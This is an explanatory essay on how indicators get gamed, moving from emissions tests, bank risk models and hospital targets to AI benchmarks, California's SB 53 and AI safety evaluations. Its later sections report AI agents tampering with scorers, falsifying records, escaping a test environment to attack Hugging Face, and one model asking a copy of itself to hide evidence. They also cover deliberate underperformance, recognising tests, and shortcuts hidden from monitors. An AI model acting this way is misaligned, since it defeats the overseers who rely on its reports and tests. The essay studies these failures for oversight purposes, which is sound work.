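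Companies can also distort an indicator across a whole industry without breaking the law. The same nonprofit compared the official carbon dioxide emissions of new European cars with emissions estimated from drivers' fuel consumption. On average, real emissions were about 9% above the official figure in 2001 and 42% above it in 2015, so much of the steady improvement in official figures did not occur in real driving. Manufacturers could produce most of this gap without illegal software, because the test procedure let them choose favourable conditions and exploit tolerances.

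An AI developer could write software to detect safety tests, such as a filter that makes a model respond more cautiously to the wording of well-known ones. A model can also learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to do so.

### German banks and their risk models

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, known as capital, so that losses don't fall on depositors. Capital is expensive, so banks prefer to hold less of it. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could either use standard risk weights or, with its supervisor's approval, estimate the risk of each loan with its own models. At a basic requirement of 8%, a loan of €1 million with a risk weight of 100% needed €80,000 of capital. If the bank's model produced a weight of 50%, the loan needed only €40,000.

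In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a 2014 working paper, Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig tested what happened when banks adopted their own models. These banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the researchers could use detailed loan records to compare loans under the two approaches.

The banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans under the model-based approach defaulted more often and lost more money than loans under the standard approach, yet they carried lower risk weights. Large banks, the main users of the models, ended up with lower capital requirements and expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks.

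The banks charged higher interest on the loans made under the model-based approach, even though their regulatory models showed less risk. This suggests that they knew the loans were riskier and weren't simply bad at forecasting, even with a financial crisis beginning in the same period. A supervisor who looked only at the models would have missed this, even after approving each one.

The comparison with AI is fairly close, because SB 53 also asks a company to assess its own risks. An AI regulator has a harder task in one respect, since loan defaults test a bank's estimates within a few years, while a developer's estimates of catastrophic risk may never be tested that way. But the regulator could look for a judgement of risk that the company makes for its own purposes, as a bank does when it sets an interest rate. If a developer tells the regulator that a model poses little danger of cyberattacks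 but keeps the model away from its own production systems, the regulator should ask why.

### Hospital targets in England

In 2001 the government began publicly rating hospitals and ambulance services in England from zero to three stars, based largely on a few targets. Managers whose organisations got no stars risked losing their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

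One target required ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Response times normally spread smoothly, but in some services a large number fell just under eight minutes and very few just over. Inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" some of their times. Another target limited the time patients spent in emergency departments to four hours. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the clock started only when they came in. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the week when the government measured performance.

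The eye hospital in Bristol is an almost exact example of the multitask problem. It had a target for how soon it saw new patients but none for follow-up appointments, so it delayed or cancelled follow-ups, which it could do without falsifying any records. A parliamentary committee heard that at least 25 patients had lost some of their sight over two years as a result of the delays and cancellations.

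The targets also produced real gains. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the last three months of 2004, although more people were using the departments. The share of life-threatening calls that the worst ambulance service reached in time rose from about 40% to nearly 70%. Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because the government had not systematically checked the data. They thought the government had been too willing to accept good news.

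Later research suggests that patients benefited a good deal from the four-hour target. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye (2018) estimated how long patients would have waited without it, using the unusual number who left just before the four hours ran out. They found that the target shortened the affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and reduced their mortality by about 14%. It also led doctors to admit more people to hospital. Many of the patients who left just before four hours were treated faster because of the target, though some of the cluster was gaming and the whole cluster would have looked like gaming to an auditor.

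The hospital case is a reason not to abandon an indicator as soon as someone games it. The four-hour target measured something patients needed, so patients benefited when hospitals hurried to meet it. A score on a public AI test is usually less closely related to what people need.

### Choosing the best of many models

Chatbot Arena is a public website where users type a question, read answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model, and investors and journalists have closely followed its rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

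Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by users' votes. "The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper, found that a few large companies had privately tested many versions of a model there and published a score only for the one they chose. Meta had as many as 27 private models on the site before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. In a simulation, testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Several members of the research team worked for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard and had complained about how rarely its own model appeared there. They disclosed this, and researchers from several universities also took part.

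LMArena, the organisation behind the site, replied that its policy on testing unreleased models was already public and open to every provider. It also objected to the simulation, arguing that a company that tries several versions and releases the one users like best is improving its product.

Simple statistics can estimate how much luck inflates the score when a developer picks the best of several versions of a model. If *n* equally good versions get scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of σ, the best score will exceed the true one by an average of about 1.5σ for *n* = 10 and 2σ for *n* = 27. With 3,000 votes on each version, σ is roughly 6 rating points, so picking the best of 27 identical models would add about 12 or 13 points. That might gain a few places in a close ranking, but most of a 100-point gain would have to come from real differences between the versions, as LMArena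 argued.

A higher score on LMArena, where users vote on models' answers, may not reflect improvements that matter outside the site. Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it described as experimental and optimised for conversation. This version gave long, chatty answers full of emojis, and it ranked second when it appeared. The version that the public could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy as expected, and changed the policy. The score accurately reflected voters' preference for the experimental version, but most people would get a different model.

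Singh and colleagues also found that large companies received much more of the data the site collected. Google got an estimated 19.2% and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models whose weights anyone can download shared 29.7%. The researchers then trained models on different mixtures of data. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, increased from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows that training on the right kind of question can double a score, but it gives little reason to think that the model improved as much at anything else. Because ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions, the experiment also doesn't show how far a model would climb on the live site.

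A safety regulator would face the same problem if developers could choose which results to submit. The best of 27 scores for refusing dangerous requests looks the same in a report as the score from a single test, so developers would have to report the number of attempts with the result. Singh and colleagues recommended permanently publishing every score, including those of private versions.

### Contamination and faulty tests

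A score can also be misleading because of the test itself. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. A model changes the code to solve each problem, and automatic checks determine whether the change works. OpenAI helped create this version in 2024, and for more than a year developers routinely advertised their results on it. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. It based this on an audit described in The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

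The audit found two flaws that pushed scores in opposite directions. Frontier models had seen some of the problems during training (contamination), which raises scores. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. A model could have written good code for every problem and still failed many of these, while one that remembered the original solutions would pass. Higher scores at the top of the ranking may therefore have reflected better memory.

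Faulty checks are not gaming, because they give wrong results without anyone having acted to raise the score. Contamination counts as gaming in the broad sense, because training on the test problems raises the score without raising the model's ability. It can happen without any intention to cheat, since the problems and their solutions were on public websites and developers train models on enormous amounts of public text.

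A misleading test score can come from contamination, a faulty check or deliberate gaming, and each leaves different evidence. Contamination is likely if a model does much better on problems published before its training data ended than on similar ones published afterwards, and more likely still if the model can recite the original solution. The check is at fault if experienced programmers judge that a rejected answer works. Evidence of deliberate gaming usually comes from the company's choices, such as collecting test questions for training or dropping unfavourable results. A regulator should disregard the affected scores in all three cases but fine the company only for deliberate gaming.

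OpenAI competes on these tests, so it has an interest in which ones people use. The audit also covered mainly problems that models often failed, so the share of faulty checks in the rest of the benchmark is probably lower. Still, these tests had gone through a round of human screening and attracted more scrutiny than most safety evaluations do. Dangerous-capability tests that a developer keeps secret are harder to contaminate, but outsiders are also less likely to notice faults in them.

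### Holding a company to its own promises

SB 53 avoids some of these problems because its indicator is whether a company follows its own safety plan. A large developer must comply with the safety framework it publishes, and if it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days (Mayer Brown, 2025). The Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). For a company at the law's revenue threshold of $500 million, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

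A company can comply either by behaving more safely or by promising less. The California State Assembly noted in its analysis of an earlier version of the bill that it did not set any particular standards for the plans. A developer that promises ten strict precautions and delivers nine has broken the law, even though it may well be safer than one that complies by promising and delivering only three.

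Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, distinguishes compliance, which means following a company's safety plan, from adequacy, which means that the plan is good enough. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI's proposal for a federal law, would have the government judge adequacy itself and set minimum standards that later revisions could not lower. ARI argues that companies can currently revise their own safety commitments at will. If the law forbade companies to weaken their plans but set no outside minimum, the safest legal strategy would be to promise little from the beginning.

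SB 53 also lacks a systematic way to verify compliance, as ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out. The state would have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions to detect breaches.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation under the new law came within six weeks of its taking effect, and it depended on the meaning of a sentence OpenAI had written. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, a watchdog group, OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such a model against deception, sabotage of safety research and concealed abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

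OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company conceded its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI also said that its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, but that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and used proxies.

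A company is entitled to explain what it meant, and a cyber safeguard might sensibly depend on how independently a model can act. But OpenAI published its explanation alongside the model it applied to, when the stricter reading would have been most inconvenient. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, and that an earlier, less advanced model had already led public tests of autonomous work. The general counsel of Encode, another advocacy group, said he did not find the text ambiguous.

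The case combines a narrow reading with a proxy the company chose itself. Courts often interpret an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it. A similar rule for safety frameworks would give developers a reason to write clearly, though it might also encourage them to write less.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The allegation shows how such a dispute can arise, but it does not establish that OpenAI broke the law.

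A company could also read SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" narrowly. The text reproduced by ETO AGORA excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. AI agents nearly always act through other software, including flawed programs written long before the model. A company could argue that the flaw was the main cause of the harm and that its model only found it.

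### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Later the same month Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage dangerous abilities. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The news site Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

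Anthropic reasoned that a company that pauses alone may not make the world safer, because careless developers would carry on and determine how fast the industry moves. The company separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also added regular risk reports and published goals for its safety work, which give outsiders more to examine than a promise about a hypothetical situation.

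Critics saw Anthropic as abandoning its commitment to pause as the time to keep it approached. A promise to pause is valuable mainly because it applies when pausing is difficult, and it was obvious from the beginning that competition would make pausing difficult. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, KQED reported.

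Anthropic may be right about unilateral pauses, and the critics may also be right about what the promise was worth. Either way, a regulator counting broken promises would have found nothing. Carrying on without adequate safeguards breaks the old policy but may comply with the new one, so a developer that changes its policy first can keep a clean record.

The rewrite did not necessarily weaken anything that California could enforce. Anthropic publishes a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and treats the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. This is legal and can let a company promise more in the voluntary document than its lawyers would otherwise accept. But readers may mistake the voluntary promises for binding ones. A regulator should judge a company by the document it can enforce, and keep old versions of both to check whether the company weakened its commitments just before a new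 model would have tested them.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The largest enforcement action so far has relied on older laws. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, as his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued the company in San Francisco. The front page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance as the legal grounds, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the unfair competition law lets the state challenge business practices that violate other statutes.

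The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how carefully it tested its models and of breaking its own internal policies. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had left the test environment. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

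According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Many of these cases may have been minor, depending on what OpenAI counts as losing control. The number also doesn't prove illegal under-reporting, since SB 53 requires reports only for much more serious incidents. But it emerged only because the state had begun to investigate the Hugging Face incident.

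The California Attorney General's Office also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. If this is true, the state still lacks the data to calculate how often these failures happen, even after making a formal demand backed by a court. OpenAI says it has been open about the failures and has worked constructively with the office.

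If the lawsuit leads a court to penalise OpenAI for assuring the public that its testing was secure, other companies will have a reason to make their testing match their assurances. They will also have a reason to give fewer assurances, unless the law requires them to describe particular precautions and lets someone else check the description.

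## What happens when AI models are trained against the indicators

Volkswagen deliberately cheated on emissions tests by using software that recognised when a car was being tested. An AI developer can get a similar result without anyone intending it, because training strengthens whatever raises a model's score, whether or not it makes the model safer.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an older experiment in which researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. The program learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin. As long as the coin stayed in the same place, researchers could not tell from the score which of the two it had learned.

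### Three routes to a misleading score

Suppose a regulator counts how often a model takes unauthorized actions in a set of test scenarios. A developer whose model does badly will probably add similar scenarios to its training and reward the model for staying within its limits. Training then strengthens whatever led to the reward, which could be a general habit of respecting limits or one confined to scenarios like those in training. Either would lower the regulator's count, but only the general habit would carry over to unfamiliar situations. Developers have good reasons to train on the faults they find, so a regulator can't simply forbid such training.

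A developer can also distort an indicator without training on it, by releasing whichever version of a model scores best. As on Chatbot Arena, part of that version's score probably comes from errors in the test. The same distortion happens more slowly if engineers keep adjusting their methods until the score improves.

Penalising misconduct can mislead a developer too, because it can penalise only what it detects. Suppose a forbidden shortcut earns a model an extra reward of *g*. A monitor catches the shortcut with probability *q*, and the developer then subtracts a penalty of *L*. On average, the shortcut changes the model's reward by

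*g* − *qL*.

If *g* is 1 and *L* is 4, training still rewards, on average, any form of the shortcut that the monitor catches less than a quarter of the time. It discourages only the more conspicuous forms. A larger penalty helps discourage forms that the monitor sometimes catches, but not those it never catches.

In an invented example, a model takes 1,000 shortcuts during a month of testing. The monitor catches the 800 conspicuous ones and misses 200 that are better hidden. After training, the conspicuous shortcuts fall to 40 and the hidden ones rise to 400. Detected misconduct has fallen by 95%, but actual misconduct has fallen by only 56%. The monitor now catches 9% of the shortcuts, down from 80%, so its lower count is a less reliable measure of misconduct than the count before training.

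*CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, gives some anecdotal support for this. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before it answers.) As the company scaled up reinforcement learning, its agents found more complex hacks that were harder to detect. More capable agents might have found such hacks without penalties, so this doesn't show that they caused the change.

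### How much of a winning score is real

The effect of choosing the best version can be calculated under simple assumptions. Let each version's score be

*S* = *T* + *E*,

where *T* is its true safety and *E* is the error in the test. Assume that both are normally distributed around zero and independent of each other, and measure everything in standard deviations of true safety, so that *T* has a variance of 1. If the error has the same variance, the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The best of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winning version therefore scores about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6.

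A formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the part of that score that is real. With both averages at zero, it becomes

expected *T* = *S* × Var(*T*) / (Var(*T*) + Var(*E*)).

If true safety and error have equal variances, half of the winner's score reflects true safety, which is therefore about 2.3. If the error variance is four times as large, the winner scores about 7.2, but only a fifth of that, or 1.4, reflects true safety.

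| Versions tested | Equal variances: winning score | Equal variances: true safety | Error variance four times as large: winning score | Error variance four times as large: true safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7.2 | 1.4 |

The less accurate test produces a higher winning score but a less safe winner. A regulator that compared two companies by their best scores, without knowing how accurate their tests were, could easily prefer the wrong company. Choosing the best-scoring version still improves true safety in every row of the table, but the winning score should not be taken at face value.

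A regulator that knew both variances could correct the score with the formula. Repeating the test would let it estimate the part of the error that varies randomly between runs. Repetition does not reveal a flaw in the test itself, such as scenarios that a model can recognise, because the flaw affects every run in the same way.

The table's assumptions are also optimistic. Versions of one model share much of their data and design, so the scores of 1,000 versions are not independent, and the winning score would usually be lower than in the table. If very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, more of the winning score will be error. The error may also depend on true safety, for example if the less safe versions are better at recognising tests. Under the table's assumptions, a higher score always means a safer model on average, but in experiments true performance can fall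 while the score keeps rising.

### Overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues demonstrated this at OpenAI in 2022. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices to predict which of two answers they will prefer. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement. Checking it against people throughout training would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large, fixed reward model as a "gold standard" instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels.

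They then optimised a language model's answers for the small models' scores in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks its favourite. At first the gold-standard score rose along with the proxy score. Beyond a certain point the proxy score kept rising while the gold-standard score fell, which the researchers call overoptimisation. For best-of-*n* sampling, the gain in the gold-standard score followed

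*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *d* measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model, and *α* and *β* are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and is back to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better true scores.

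Gao and colleagues point out that simple random error cannot explain the fall, because in their formula the true score always rises with the proxy. Either the errors were distributed differently or another variant of Goodhart's law applied.

The experiment used small models by current standards, and its gold standard was an AI model. Later research has found the same pattern in other settings. Some training methods use people's preferences directly, without a separate reward model, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that they overoptimise too. The study used GPT-4's judgements as a substitute for true quality, and the formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Models also tended to pick up simple features such as the length of an answer. Correcting for length did not stop the overoptimisation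 and might have made it worse, so removing one known shortcut is not enough to make a proxy safe to optimise.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, the largest possible improvement is roughly proportional to

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is a limit on how far the language model may move from its starting point. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, further optimisation has nothing reliable to work with and may do harm. The researchers tested the dependence on data with a gold-standard model of 70 billion weights and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained about 95% or more of the variation in every setting, although a plain logarithm did almost as well in several. They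 did not use human preferences.

In this formula, using 500 times as many comparisons raises the limit on improvement by only about 40%. Safety tests differ from preference data, but if something similar holds for them, a test with a few hundred questions can guide only a small amount of training before its score stops being informative. Making the test several times longer would not help much.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheats

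In June 2026 METR tried to measure the ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models later involved in the Hugging Face incident. METR uses a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. The result depended mainly on how METR treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

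| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given; far outside the reliable range |

If a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, Sol would be exempt under METR's standard method of scoring cheating and covered under the other two. The confidence interval under the standard method also extends well above 24 hours. The legislature would have to specify which method to use, and none of the three is clearly right.

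Counting cheating as failure treats a model that could have done the task honestly as if it could not, so a model that cheats often and obviously will look less capable than it is. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold would have little reason to stop the cheating. Cheating that METR failed to notice would still count as success, so the result also depends on how well METR detects cheating.

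Counting cheating as success gives a model credit for work it did not do. But a regulator worried about cyberattacks would want to know if a model can find flaws in a test environment. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the test are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

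METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of existing models and could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. This seems reasonable, but a regulator applying a fixed threshold could not have used its judgment in this way. METR also cautioned against treating its work as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions.

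METR found the visible misconduct partly reassuring, because if OpenAI was catching and reporting this much cheating and concealment, it would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies. In one incident that OpenAI reported, a model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. METR could become more concerned if detected misconduct fell sharply in future models, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A regulator that judged developers by their number of detected violations would see the same fall as progress.

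### What the Hugging Face agents were trying to do

Two months later METR took up a similar question when it investigated why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Many of the agents had received hacking tasks that the test's designers had unintentionally made impossible, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents developed a universal cheat within four hours.

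The agents could by then produce a correct-looking answer to any of the tasks. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, and they spent days on joint projects to deceive or tamper with the scoring process. The attack grew out of these projects. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to want mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. As METR understood it, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were worried about.

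The evidence for this motive is fairly direct but imperfect. The investigators had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. This was too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact confidential information, although METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise.

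The agents' attack on another company was a side effect of their attempts to raise a score. No one at OpenAI wanted the attack, and it did not help the agents solve their tasks. The agents also falsified their own records because they thought the records would affect the score. METR found successful falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all of it on a small scale.

### How often models recognise tests

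The agents knew that they were being scored, whereas evaluators testing alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developer intends, usually want to know what it would do if it did not think it was being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 experts from over 30 countries, found that some models can now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to its press release, carried by AAP as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems* adds that, according to the report, this behaviour has become more common, as has exploiting loopholes in evaluations.

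OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines a stage of reinforcement learning for the company's o3 model that was meant to improve its abilities and included no alignment training. During this stage, the share of alignment tests that the model identified as tests in its chain of thought rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model also wrote more about how graders or monitors might judge its answers, which the researchers call metagaming. Longer chains of thought did not explain the increase.

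In one scenario, o3 was given information that scoring above a certain level on a set of questions would block its release. Its awareness of the test increased during training in this version, but not in a version where scoring below that level would block release. Deliberate underperformance in the scenario rose from 1.7% at the end of this training stage to 10.8% in the released model. Any rule that adds restrictions when a model scores too high on a test of dangerous abilities creates the same incentive to underperform if the model has information about the rule.

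Another scenario tested whether the model would falsify a log. After further training, including alignment training, misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model now behaved well for good reasons or had merely stopped writing down its reasoning.

System cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models, show that the problem continued in 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested. In the June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported significant rates of test awareness and reasoning about grading, which the model did not always put into words. Forkast reported that the evaluator Apollo Research found test awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, when the model was set to reason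 at length.

Evaluators can sometimes detect that a model is aware of being tested, even when it doesn't say so, by examining the activity inside its network. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that in about 29% of transcripts this method found the model Mythos Preview considering that it might be in a test. The percentages from different tests do not form a trend, because the scenarios and the definitions of awareness differed. A model that rarely mentions a test may have failed to notice it, or may have noticed without writing about it.

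A model's awareness of being tested is easier to measure than the effect of that awareness on its behaviour. In the most informative experiments, researchers suppress the internal activity associated with being tested and observe what changes. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, it found modest increases in some kinds of misconduct, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic's tests may therefore have underestimated how often the model would help with misuse. But noticing that a request looks contrived may also be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would help the model do so in real use too. For the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic judged that awareness had "only modest behavioral effects" but was worth watching.

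The UK government's AI Security Institute placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company to test whether they would sabotage safety research and how well they could tell the simulation from real use (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). The institute had the full chains of thought for the three Anthropic models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5. Without a model's chain of thought, an evaluator has to infer from its actions whether it noticed the test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators now need access to a model's internals to test reliably for deception.

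### Tests that still predict behaviour

Testing can still be useful when models can recognize that they are being evaluated. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that uses conversations from people who allow their data to be used to improve models. The company replaces the old model's last answer in each conversation with one from the new model, then counts the undesirable answers to estimate how often the new model will produce them after release. Once the model is released, the company compares this estimate with the model's behavior in real conversations.

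OpenAI applied the method to about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, it recorded its predictions in advance. The median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that occurred 10 times in 100,000 messages, the method might have predicted 15. The worst errors were around a factor of 10. The method would also have revealed a new kind of misconduct before release, in which GPT-5.1 used a web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search.

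Models seemed unable to tell the simulated conversations from real ones. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones and almost all of the traditional tests. Much of evaluation awareness may therefore come from artificial test questions, which evaluators could replace.

The method's main limitation is that it cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Behaviour at that rate would occur about 5,000 times in a billion messages. The method therefore provides little evidence about rare, severe misconduct. It also depends partly on the model's chain of thought remaining readable.

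The method would be harder for a regulator to use than for a developer, because only developers have recent private conversations. When OpenAI repeated it with 100,000 conversations from a public collection, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Estimates from the public data were still accurate enough for a rough independent check.

Tests can also miss faults that appear only when people use a model for longer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and improved the model before restoring limited access. OpenAI reports that improving the model's performance on these tests also made its behaviour safer in real use.

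After the Hugging Face attack, the company similarly built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permitted scope. OpenAI reported that, without the safeguards used in the released product, Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. This could be a large improvement. But according to OpenAI's own research on metagaming, turning detected misconduct into tests and then improving results on those tests may keep selecting for models that change their behaviour depending on whether they are monitored.

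Outside testing suggests that the improvement did not extend to every situation. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Astra often acted outside its permitted scope without the user's approval. The post also reports that Apollo Research caught Astra falsifying data less often than Sol in a simulated research task (0.17% of cases, compared with 0.36%). A regulator could accept that Astra was better than Sol on the problem OpenAI had targeted and still ask for results from tests the company had not used to improve the model.

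### Keeping the chain of thought out of training

A model's chain of thought can reveal misconduct that its final answer hides, so a developer might be tempted to use it in training, for example by lowering the reward whenever the model writes that it intends to cheat. OpenAI's policy is that automated graders should judge a model's answers and actions during reinforcement learning without seeing its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that a model rewarded for well-behaved reasoning may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while continuing to misbehave. The company says its earlier research showed that this can happen.

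The policy keeps one source of evidence out of the training reward so that this evidence can remain informative about the result. METR also viewed OpenAI's restraint favourably in its assessment of Sol, because such restraint reduces the pressure on a model to conceal its intentions.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have broken this separation by accident. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen chains of thought during some of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It discovered the error using a new automated system. OpenAI found no clear sign that the chains of thought had become less revealing, but it could not rule out subtler effects. Redwood Research, an outside reviewer, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis (*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*).

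Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while training Mythos. The same technical error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that the company should have changed its development process after an earlier error of the same kind. A developer's statement that it does not train on a signal is therefore weak evidence unless someone checks the training system.

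A developer that keeps the chain of thought out of training gives up the most direct way to correct the bad reasoning it sees. It has to change the model's behaviour by other means and tolerate reasoning that would look terrible if a newspaper published it. Reading the chains of thought also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI says that monitoring all of Astra's external use that involves tools comes with "significant compute cost".

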